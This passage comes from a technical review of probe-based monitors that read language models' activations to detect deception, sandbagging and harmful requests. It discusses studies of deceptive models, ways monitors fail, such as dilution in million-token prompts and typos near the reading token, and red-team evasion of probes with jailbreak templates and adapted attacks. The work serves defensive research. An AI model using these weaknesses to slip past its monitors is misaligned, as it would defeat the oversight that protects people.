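Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether a classifier could recognise these sentences in a setting it had not been trained on. A classifier using the final layer's activation at each sentence's last token reached an AUROC of 0.645 to 0.714, depending on the model. Measures of that token's attention pattern did about as well, and combining the two raised the best result to 0.755. Classifiers that used only the words never exceeded 0.544. The activations therefore held information beyond the vocabulary, though not enough for a reliable alarm. A monitor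 might do better by reading middle layers, which often work better than the final one. Recognising a deceptive trace would also be easier than finding the exact sentence where the deception took hold.

The computation behind the commitment was concentrated too, in a small share of the attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens. Merrill and Srivastava replaced the activations of selected heads during the deceptive sentence with activations from an honest continuation. They chose the smallest set of heads that at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence in the card game. That set ranged from 8 heads (0.8% of the model's total) to 128 (8.3%). In the four other settings, replacing the same heads lowered the probability by 31% to 77%, while replacing randomly chosen heads usually lowered it by less than 15%.

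A monitor does not necessarily have to read those particular heads. Their output enters the residual stream, where a probe on a later layer can pick it up, so a signal from a few heads can be readable in many places.

Some evidence is strongest before the model has written anything. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to predict hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC fell from 0.663 at the end of the prompt to 0.580 at the fourth position in the reply. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.630 to 0.601. A monitor that began reading with the reply would have missed the best position in both models. These signals are weak, however, and models with fewer than 400 million parameters showed either a later peak or no signal.

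### The same probe method on different tokens

The choice of tokens can reverse a probe's ranking. One test used probes on Llama-3.2-3B to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The probes were trained on 287 role-played conversations, some honest and some deceptive, and then scored 912 multiple-choice answers. A probe that averaged over the whole response had an AUROC of 0.221, which means it rated the honest answer as more deceptive in 78% of honest-deceptive pairs. A probe trained and tested on only the final four tokens had an AUROC of 0.577, slightly better than chance.

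Changing the wording had opposite effects on the two probes. When a fixed sentence stating the same chosen answer replaced each response, the whole-response AUROC rose to 0.428, while the final-four-token AUROC fell to 0.385. Neither probe was useful in practice, and the cause of the opposite effects is unclear. The fixed sentence removed the reasoning on which the honest and deceptive labels were based, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format. A question's source dataset alone also predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.946, and the probes may have picked up on differences between datasets. Still, a deception probe's result means little unless it is reported with the tokens the probe read.

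*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* gives a cleaner comparison, using true and false answers and positive and negative reviews. When a direction fitted at the last token was used to score every token, taking the maximum score gave an AUROC 0.04 to 0.10 lower than scoring the last token alone. Averaging the activations and fitting a new direction to the averages kept the AUROC within 0.016 of the last-token result. The average includes the last token, but that token contributes little in a review of up to 120 words. The other tokens therefore seem to have held nearly as much information, in a form that the old direction did not match. A developer who moves a probe to new tokens should retrain it on them.

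The largest comparison suggests that the layer and tokens a probe reads matter much less than its training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B. Each probe learned to tell apart identical factual statements that followed either an honest or a dishonest instruction. The probes differed in the wording of the instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the shares were 71.0%, 5.8% and 0.3%.

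Natarajan and colleagues also found that, on one set of lies told under pressure, a probe trained with the standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, while one trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. When they trained and tested a probe on the same kind of deception, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The evidence was nearly always present at the layer the probes read, but most probes missed it because they had learned the wrong direction.

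However, the share of variation that a factor explains depends on how widely the researchers vary it. Natarajan and colleagues tried dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers, all between about 48% and 74% of the model's depth. Four of their five token choices were overlapping stretches of the same short response. Their result is good evidence that small changes in which tokens or layers this kind of probe reads rarely matter. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of skipping the prompt, reading an early layer, or reading one token at the end of a long conversation.

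### Which layers work best

The best layer to probe depends on the task. Bajwa and Poesio tested all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and got the best results at layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes conversations. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to compute. Their deception examples had a median of six tokens for the probe to read, while the high-stakes examples had 58 and described whole situations. To recognise sycophancy, the model has to combine the stance of the reply with the truth of the user's claim.

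The best depth also varies between models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used the same type of deception probe on several models. It read layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, following earlier work, and layer 47 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, after a search over layers and instructions.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Layer chosen | Depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
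| Deception | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 59% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| High stakes | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 32 | 63% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Deception | Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 80 | 28% | *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* |
| Deception | Qwen3-32B | 47 of 64 | 73% | *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* |
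| Model ignores an altered step | Gemma-2-9B | 10 of 42 | 24% | Jia and Mu |
| Model follows an altered step | Gemma-2-9B | 28 of 42 | 67% | Jia and Mu |

Choosing the right layer may matter less than the table suggests, because the best layer is often only slightly better than its neighbours. Bajwa and Poesio's AUROC for deception on the training data was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared ten depths in three models and found that, from three-eighths of the depth onwards, the AUROC for any one task and model varied by at most 0.04. Early layers were clearly worse. For predicting whether a model could answer a factual question, the AUROC was 0.65 to 0.78 at one-eighth of the depth, but 0.92 to 0.95 at the best layer.

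Layers with similar AUROCs may not be interchangeable in a working monitor, because their detection rates can still differ greatly at a low false positive rate, as happened with similar AUROCs in David and colleagues' typo experiment. Most layer comparisons don't report results at a low false positive rate. They also use ordinary data, so they don't show whether a monitor on a single layer is easier to fool deliberately.

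Two layers with similar accuracy may also make different mistakes, in which case reading both helps. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a probe for harmful prompts on the last token at every layer of seven models. The signal often emerged in intermediate layers and weakened in later ones. Adjacent layers largely duplicated each other, but layers further apart could hold complementary information, so they combined a few dissimilar layers. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' finding that probes on fewer layers did worse, and suggests that a few well-spaced layers could recover some of the lost performance.

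The best layer can also depend on which tokens the probe reads. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, the forbidden concept becomes harder to read from the last token after the early layers, but with mean pooling across tokens it remains readable almost to the final layer. A search over layers at one token position can therefore miss evidence in other tokens at the same layers.

### Information that the model does not use

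A probe can find information in an activation even when that information does not affect what the model does next. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing models' internals, warns that high probe accuracy alone does not show that a model uses the information.

The tokens and layers where a probe can read information aren't always the ones where the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the same tokens' activations changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count there.

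Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a deception probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give false answers about factual statements and examined a probe for truth at layer 20. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many simpler features, to compare the features that counted most in the probe with those that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both lists, though chance would give fewer than one.

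They then removed groups of features and checked whether the answer changed. Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing random features flipped 1%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, but had a much larger effect on the probe's own score. Much of the information this probe measured therefore accompanied the model's answer but did little to produce it. The experiment covers one probe, one model and one simple task, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

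Steering experiments, which add a probe's direction to the activations to test whether the behaviour changes, give mixed results. Jia and Mu's probes could predict whether a model would follow an error, but adding the corresponding direction did not change the model's behaviour at any strength or layer they tried. Using eight directions at once, at the highest strength, changed 14 of the 57 error-following cases. Bajwa and Poesio found that steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both sycophancy and high-stakes conversations, about ten layers before the best layer for detection. By the layer where a property is easiest to detect, the model may already have done much of the computation that depends on it.

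A monitor can detect misconduct without reading its cause, as long as it reads a signal that reliably occurs with the misconduct. But if the model does not use that signal, the signal can disappear without a change in behaviour, for example during further training. A signal that the misconduct depends on is harder to lose, because removing it would tend to disrupt the misconduct too.

The distinction also makes it harder to choose which positions to monitor. A developer who ranks positions by probe accuracy would have skipped the middle-layer tokens in the counting models, even though those tokens helped determine the answer. This would do no harm if their effect later became readable at a position the monitor covers, but a monitor that has to raise an alarm before the model acts may not be able to wait.

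## What happens when the evidence moves by accident?

A user can accidentally weaken a monitor trained on shorter or tidier text by pasting a large codebase into a prompt or mistyping a word near the end of a message. Two experiments from 2026 tested this by changing the length of the prompt or the typing while leaving the harmful request in place. Both compared several pooling rules.

### A short request in a very long prompt

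Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to detect cyberattack requests on 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several messages. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

They chose the threshold on the same validation set, which held only short attacks and short harmless prompts. The threshold had to minimize a weighted average of the false positive rate (FPR) and the miss rate (FNR, for false negative rate):

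$$L = \frac{50 \cdot \text{FPR} + 5 \cdot \text{FNR}}{55}$$

One extra percentage point of false alarms therefore counted as much as ten extra points of misses. These weights suit a service where nearly all traffic is harmless. But the set had no long prompts, so this procedure did not correct for the effect of length on the pooled score.

The long test prompts consisted mostly of code. Kramár and colleagues made the harmless ones by adding public code repositories on related subjects to ordinary coding questions until the prompts approached the model's limit of about a million tokens. The prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

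| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention within rolling windows (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax, default number of heads | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Linear, trained with a mean, used with exponential smoothing | 1.73% | 13.55% |
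| Trained with attention, used with a maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |

The mean probe missed almost every attack, as expected when a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets only about 0.01% of the weight.

An attention probe can give the request more weight, but the difference in query scores that it needs grows with the length of the prompt. For $m$ relevant tokens to get half the weight in a prompt of $n$ tokens, their query scores must exceed the others by

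$$d = \ln\frac{n-m}{m}$$

For a 100-token request, the required difference is 2.2 in a 1,000-token prompt and 9.1 in a 900,000-token prompt. A probe that had learned a difference of only 2.2 would give the request about 0.1% of the weight in the longer prompt. Training on short prompts does little to push the difference higher, which probably explains why the attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks. It flagged none of the harmless long prompts, which contradicts Kramár and colleagues' description of its problem as flagging too much on long prompts.

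### Was the evidence still there?

A long conversation can defeat a monitor by changing how the model represents the evidence, as well as by diluting it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model may represent the same information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end. The changes affected information relevant to the conversation, while representations of generic information mostly stayed the same. A probe trained on short conversations could therefore get the wrong answer on a long one even if it read the right token and gave it full weight, so changing the pooling rule would not fix the error.

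In the Gemini test, however, changing the pooling rule let the probes catch nearly all the attacks. A linear probe trained the same way as the mean probe, but used with exponential smoothing, missed 1.73% of attacks, while the mean probe missed 99.13%. Switching an attention-trained probe to a maximum rule cut its misses from 87.88% to zero. The token scores must therefore have contained evidence of the attacks, which the original rules had averaged away. Both changes also caused many false alarms, so this evidence was not always easy to distinguish from stray high scores in harmless code.

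Training on long prompts worked too. The attention probe's miss rate fell to 1.34%, and it flagged 1.17% of the harmless prompts. Its design had not changed, so an attention probe can find a short request among a million tokens if its training examples require it. But this training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The activations for the full set of long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to build a system to move them in and out during training.

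The selected probe came close to this result with short training prompts alone, since tokens outside its windows cannot dilute the averages inside them.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

MultiMax missed fewer long attacks than the selected probe but flagged about six times as many harmless prompts. At these rates, replacing the selected probe with MultiMax would catch about 26 more of every 1,000 long attacks and falsely flag about 65 more of every 1,000 long harmless prompts.

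Most of these false alarms seem to have been caused by the length of the prompts rather than their subject. MultiMax flagged only 0.3% of short coding prompts, and the long harmless prompts came from the same collection of coding questions. The version with 20 heads flagged 1.12% of short prompts and 82.14% of long ones. Any monitor that takes a maximum is prone to this increase in false alarms as prompts get longer.

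Small differences between the best probes may be due to chance. Kramár and colleagues removed 1,711 long attacks whose underlying requests also appeared in the training data, which left 436. Nearly all the published miss rates correspond to a whole number of misses out of 231, so the test probably used about half of the 436. If so, the selected probe missed seven attacks and MultiMax missed one. The mean and attention probes failed far too often for chance to explain.

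The selected probe's result may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose it after comparing the designs on the test data. Its miss rate depends on the threshold. When the weight on misses was reduced from 5 to 1, it missed 9.96% of the long attacks instead of 3.03%, while its false positive rate fell from 1.23% to 0.37%. The attention probe did badly under both settings, missing 92.21% with the lower weight. It raised no false alarms, so a threshold set on long prompts might have helped, but the published rates don't show how well it ranked attacks above harmless prompts.

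An overall score can hide a large failure. The attention probe missed seven out of eight long attacks, yet its weighted error across all the test sets was 3.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe.

Long prompts were also difficult for monitors that read the text instead of the activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%, both with false positive rates below 1%. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41%.

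Windows also did not solve the opposite problem, in which the evidence is spread out. In conversations that began harmlessly and became malicious over several messages, the selected probe missed 26.25% of the attacks, compared with 63.32% for the mean probe and 13.51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How a typing error affects nearby tokens

The second experiment changed a few characters in the messages and kept their length about the same. David and colleagues, at the security company Zenity, trained probes to detect malicious messages, using 168,440 unaltered examples (32.4% malicious) from 29 public datasets. They then added an average of 3.3 common typing errors to each test message, mostly near the end.

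The large rotation at the mistyped token helps to explain why the last-token probe then missed so many more malicious messages. If an activation keeps its length $R$ but turns by an angle $\theta$, the distance between its old and new positions is $2R\sin(\theta/2)$. The score of a linear probe with weights $w$ can therefore change by at most

$$|\Delta s| \le 2\,\lVert w\rVert\,R\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

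At 50°, near the middle of the range David and colleagues measured, the limit on the change is 0.85 times $\lVert w\rVert R$. The actual change may be much smaller, depending on the direction of the turn. The errors hardly changed the score of the typical malicious message, but for one in twenty, the score fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to take many confident detections below the threshold.

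The effect fades quickly. Within about ten tokens after the error, the change in angle fell below 15% of its size at the error. In one measurement, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message turned the final activation by only 4.7°, which lowers the limit on the score change to about a tenth of its value at 50°. The decay appeared at all four layers measured in Llama-3.1-8B and was similar in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, although the change in angle rose temporarily at two middle layers in Qwen3-8B.

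The likely reason is that a typo replaces one token with another, so the activation at that position starts from a different vector. The later tokens stay the same and receive information about the typo only through attention, mixed with information from the rest of the message. The model can also often infer the intended word from context.

### Local errors and errors everywhere

David and colleagues compared five kinds of probe on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In a second test, they put a typo in every second word, which altered about half of the content tokens. They describe this as a stress test rather than a model of ordinary typing. The table gives the drop in detection rate, in percentage points, at a 1% false positive rate.

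| Probe | Tokens read | A few errors, mostly near the end | An error in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last one | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean | Last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network (MLP), mean | All | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | All | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax | All | 0.5 | 3.9 |

With a few local errors, every probe that read the full message lost at most 0.5 points, and the mean over the last 16 tokens lost less than one. A more powerful classifier did not make up for reading fewer tokens. When David and colleagues replaced the linear probe at the last token with a small neural network, the network lost 12.5 points.

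Averaging helps here because it reduces the influence of any small group of tokens, including those with typos. The same effect caused it to fail on the long Gemini prompts, where the monitor missed harmful requests that were confined to a small group of tokens.

The protection weakens when typos occur throughout the text, because few tokens are then far from a typo and the effects of neighbouring typos add up. In a separate test with two typos in one prompt, the disturbance after the second was 1.8 to 2 times as large as with the first alone. The neural network that averages over all tokens lost 16.8 points, more than the last-token probe lost in either test. David and colleagues explain that a uniform average includes every damaged token, while attention and a maximum can favour less damaged ones.

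That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. The linear probe that averaged the last 16 tokens also had no way to exclude damaged tokens, yet it lost only 4.5 points. It differed from the worst probe in both how many tokens it read and having no neural network. The study did not include a linear probe that averaged the whole message, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The attention probe's apparent advantage over the 16-token mean is also uncertain, because its loss varied by about 1.8 points between repetitions of the test.

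Heavy errors also change the model's responses, as well as the monitor's input. David and colleagues had a language model compare the responses to clean and mistyped prompts. Across both kinds of error, this judge found that the responding model had understood the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, between 82% and 96% of the responses were substantially the same with a few local errors, and between 50% and 76% with errors in every second word. Some of the activation changes in the stress test may therefore reflect a real change in how the model handled the request.

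### Reading a few tokens later

A developer with a last-token probe can switch to one that reads the whole message, but this means replacing part of a working system. David and colleagues tested two remedies in which the probe still reads a single token.

The first was to train the probe on messages with typing errors. This cut the loss from 12.0 points to 3.7 without reducing detection on clean text. But the developer has to guess which errors users will make, and some of the loss remained even when a test used a single kind of error from the training set.

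The second remedy relies on the rapid decay. The system adds the same text, about 30 tokens long, after every user message, and the probe reads the last token of this text, so any typo is at least that far away. The system then discards the stored computation for the added tokens so that they do not affect the reply.

With a probe retrained for the new position, detection fell by only 0.6 points, from 99.26% on clean messages to 98.65% on messages with local errors. That loss is almost as small as the attention probe's, which reads the whole message. For this type of error, a selective monitor can be nearly as robust as a dense one if it reads in the right place. The published tests of this remedy cover only local errors. When errors occur throughout a message, reading later may help less, because the last token draws on a message that is damaged everywhere.

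The extra tokens added little delay, less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and between 71 and 135 milliseconds for 32 requests processed together. Putting the added text in a separate system message, rather than at the end of the user's message, roughly halved the disturbance that remained at the reading point.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' follow-up questions also move the reading to text that the developer controls, but their purpose is to gather evidence rather than to avoid noise. The same added text might do both, but neither study tested that.

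The measurements of rotation cover three models, but the probe tests cover only one, at layer 31, the last before the output. David and colleagues do not claim that their mixture of errors matches what real users type. Some errors also change how the model splits a word into tokens, and the probe tests do not separate this effect from the errors' other effects.

### Unfamiliar data does more damage than typos

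A new kind of text is a bigger change than typing errors. David and colleagues also trained each probe on all but one of their datasets and tested it on the one left out. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the last-token probe caught an average of 38.9% of the malicious ones at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 97.4% when the training and test messages came from the same datasets. The best of the standard designs, the attention probe, caught 46.3%.

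Local typing errors lowered the last-token probe's result by a further 3.5 points, to 35.4%. On several datasets, the probe had already caught so few messages that its detection rate could hardly fall further, so the smaller loss does not mean it had become more robust. The added text raised detection on clean messages to 47.2%, but typing errors then lowered it by 4.5 points. On unfamiliar data, the added text helped by raising the initial detection rate, not by making the probe more resistant to typos.

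The probes failed on different datasets. At a fixed threshold, the last-token probe flagged every example in a set of attacks delivered through an AI agent's software tools, while MultiMax flagged only 6.6%. But the last-token probe also flagged 92.7% of the examples in a dataset of harmless tool use, where MultiMax flagged 0.1%. Neither probe seems to have learned to distinguish harmful from harmless tool use, so the last-token probe's result on the attacks is not a strong argument for reading the last token.

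Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, compared ways of combining tokens on unfamiliar data more directly. Their probes predict whether a model's answer is correct, not whether a request is harmful. They measured how well a probe's scores identify the unreliable answers:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

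Calculating the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) involves removing answers one by one, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and tracking the average quality of the rest. The PRR is the area under the resulting curve, $A$, scaled so that a perfect order scores 1 and a random order scores 0. A negative value means the order is worse than random.

Averaging over the response tokens generalized best, with a mean PRR of 0.27 across two kinds of unfamiliar data and two models, compared with 0.20 for the last response token and 0.16 for the last prompt token. Averaging over prompt and response tokens together gave only 0.07. Including the prompt also lowered performance in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*.

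Stacey and colleagues repeated this comparison on six models and found that averaging clearly outperformed the last token only when the test data were very unfamiliar. When the probes had trained only on summaries and were tested on questions and answers, averaging had a mean PRR of 0.20 and the last token 0.08. When they had trained on a mixture of other datasets, including some of the same kind as the test set, both methods scored 0.27. On familiar data, averaging scored 0.59 and the last token 0.57, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have seen almost no reason to prefer either method.

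Even a randomly chosen response token did slightly better than the last one on unfamiliar data, with a mean PRR of 0.22. The last token may carry more information about a dataset's format, and a probe that learns to rely on this information can make errors on other datasets. But in two of the three test sets the answers averaged about two words, so a random token was often the last one anyway, and averaging over so few tokens could dilute the signal only a little. The result therefore supports averaging over a short response, but not over a long prompt.

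On longer responses, *When Do Model Internals Help?* also found an advantage for averaging. It tested four probes on responses from Qwen2.5-32B, with thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 1%. The actual rates on the test data were between 2.5% and 6.8%, so a threshold can miss its target rate even when the monitor still ranks responses well. The mean and attention probes both had a rate of 3.9%, so they can be compared directly. The mean probe caught 89.6% of the unsafe responses and the attention probe caught 85.5%. The last-token probe caught 73.7%, at a false positive rate of 2.5%.

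The ranking changed when the probes monitored each response as the model wrote it. The rolling-window probe then caught 91.3% of the unsafe responses and raised a false alarm on 1.7% of the safe ones. The mean probe caught about as many, 90.8%, but raised false alarms on 8.1%. It also reacted later, typically after 29% of the response, compared with 14% for the rolling window.

The choice of layer mattered on unfamiliar data too. In Stacey and colleagues' tests on two models, probes scored 0.58 on the middle layer and 0.52 on the final layer when the data was familiar. Probes trained on a different task scored 0.25 on the middle layer and −0.05 on the final layer. David and colleagues read only a final layer, so a probe on a middle layer might have lost less on their unfamiliar datasets.

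## Does red-teaming show that monitors which read less are easier to evade?

Typing errors and long prompts weaken a monitor by accident, but someone who wants forbidden help can search for inputs that weaken it on purpose. Developers imitate such people by red-teaming, which means having testers or another model try to get past their safeguards. The published results suggest that red-teamers succeed more often against monitors that read less. However, the largest live comparison used monitors that read text rather than activations, and the clearest test of activation monitors used old attacks.

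### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Cunningham and colleagues compared two systems under live attack. The older system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. The reply classifier did not read the prompt, so it could miss a reply that looked harmful only in the context of the question. The newer system used a single classifier that read the prompt and then the whole exchange as the reply appeared. These classifiers were separate language models, so the comparison is evidence about wide coverage in general and only indirectly about activation monitors.

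Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer on a checklist of key information. A technique that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older system (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one (0.0088 per thousand).

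The older system's rate is about twice as high, but the counts are small. The newer system received 24.5% of all the queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, it should have accounted for about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities, and the probability of finding two or fewer would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

A gap this large in the newer system's favour would therefore occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the newer system's rate runs from about a twentieth to about twice the older system's rate. This calculation assumes that the discoveries were independent, but one skilled tester can find several related vulnerabilities, which makes chance differences larger.

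Besides differing in coverage, the two systems protected different models. The older one protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size is harder to dismiss. The older system used a smaller language model to check replies than to check prompts, while the newer one used the larger model for both, at 50% more computation. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger model rather than from seeing the prompt and reply together.

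Two later systems also read the whole exchange. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the first and one in about 198,000 to the second. In total, the systems that read whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older system, which did not. If the true rates were equal, the older system would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. This is better evidence that the rates differ, but it doesn't show why, because the later systems also had newer classifiers. The researchers had also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and given testers sample questions with checklists, although the samples are unlikely to explain the lower rate because they should have made testers more effective.

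Only the last of these systems included an activation probe. The single vulnerability testers found in it does not show that the probe helped, because they would have found one or none about half the time if it had been just as vulnerable as the system before it. These counts also depend on who is testing. No participant in the reward programme found a technique that worked on all eight questions against the first of the two later systems, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

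Getting past a monitor can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks of a kind that had exposed weaknesses in the older system. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. This is why the campaigns graded the detail of the answers instead of counting every unflagged reply as a success. For the same reason, a monitor's miss rate alone can overstate how much help attackers get.

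### More layers, tested on recorded attacks

The same team tested layer coverage with activation probes on Claude Sonnet 4. They used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all from testers whose work had never been used for training. They set every probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so no probe could gain an advantage by flagging more harmless traffic.

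About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and probes that read fewer layers consistently let more through. This is the most direct evidence that reading less of the model's internals weakens a monitor, because the comparison varied the number of layers within one kind of probe. But the testers had produced the attacks before the comparison, so no attacker could adapt to the particular probes. The result therefore shows that extra layers help against existing attacks, but not how much harder they make it to devise a new one.

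### Evidence before the last token

A similar limit applies to a test of token coverage. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests, using only the last token of each prompt. On new plain requests, the probes caught about 95% of the harmful ones in each of three models. When Doda put the same requests into published jailbreak templates, which are designed to get a model to give help it would normally refuse, detection fell to 86.9% in Mistral-7B, 72.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and 63.6% in OLMo3-7B.

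Doda then ran the same probes over earlier tokens. In every missed jailbreak where a search could locate the original request, the probe scored the tokens of that request highly. This is weak evidence that the jailbreaks were missed because the monitor read the wrong tokens. Taking the maximum score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in a test set chosen to sound dangerous, so a high score somewhere in the prompt did not separate the two groups. The probe had also been trained only on last tokens, so its scores elsewhere may not have meant the same thing.

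A second method gives better evidence. Doda trained two simple statistical models of how activations change from token to token, one on harmful prompts and one on harmless prompts, and scored each new prompt by which model fitted it better:

$$s = \frac{\log P_1(z) - \log P_0(z)}{T}$$

Here $z$ is the sequence of activations over the $T$ tokens of the user's message, each compressed to 64 numbers, and $P_1$ and $P_0$ are its probabilities under the models trained on harmful and harmless prompts. The method caught between 97.0% and 98.1% of the jailbreaks, including at least 89% of those the last-token probe had missed. It flagged 6% to 15% of the dangerous-sounding harmless prompts, compared with 23% to 36% for the last-token probes. Both methods were trained on the same plain requests, so the improvement did not come from having seen jailbreaks. The last-token probes had therefore missed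 usable evidence, although the new method also had a different statistical design. Because it divides by $T$, it might still miss a short harmful request in a very long message, and Doda leaves tests of length and of adapted attacks to future work.

The advantage of wider coverage was smaller in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which measured detection with F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Adding 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts lowered the F1 of a last-token detector from 86.3 to 81.5. A version that took the maximum over layers fell less, from 85.9 to 83.8. A test on unpadded prompts alone would therefore have slightly favoured the detector that was less robust to padding.

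### Why recorded attacks say less

Recorded attacks are useful for comparing monitors because every monitor faces the same inputs. But someone attacking a real system can learn from failed attempts and keep trying until one works. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who submits published jailbreaks without access to the detector from one who optimizes against it, and calls the second a stronger threat.

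Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. As with false alarms from a maximum, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-q)^k$, where $q$ is the chance of success on each. The all-layer probe missed 1.4% of recorded attacks. If $q$ were 1.4%, 50 attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and some requests are much harder than others, but it shows why a low miss rate on recorded attacks is compatible with a high success rate for a persistent attacker.

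Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe that read one middle layer of Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. The probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an automated attack adapted to it. Lowering the threshold would not have been practical, because all 300 scored well below it and the probe was already blocking 26% of the harmless prompts in the same benchmark.

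The zero is partly a product of the design, because the attack only accepted prompts that the probe let through. It is fairer to measure how often the attack still obtained a harmful answer. It succeeded on 73% of requests with the probe in place and 74% with no safeguard, so having to avoid the probe barely reduced its success rate.

However, adaptation to the probe may not have been the main cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed also took 100 prompts from an attack on the unprotected model and ran them with the probe switched on. The prompts succeeded 75% of the time with the probe and 76% without it. The probe was weak against this type of attack whether or not the attacker knew about it, and a recorded set of such attacks would have revealed the weakness. Recorded tests are misleading mainly when they omit relevant attacks. In the same study, a separate language model that checked prompts and replies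 let through 3% of one type of automated attack and 19% of another, although the second type had about a thirtieth as many attempts.

A high block rate can also overstate how much harm a monitor prevents. On Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but prevented very few harmful answers, because the model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway.

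These failures of single-layer probes do not prove that monitoring more layers would have helped. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that the detection rate of HiddenDetect, an activation-based monitor, fell to near zero under attacks adapted to it, and attributes this to monitoring too little of the network. This is plausible, but an adapted attack might also have defeated a monitor with more layers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their middle-layer probe with one on an early layer, attacks succeeded on 75% of requests, so the combination did no better than having no safeguard. The early-layer probe was poor at recognising harm even in plain prompts, which makes this a weak test of wider coverage, though it does show that adding a layer with a poor probe is not enough.

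### Google's red-team results

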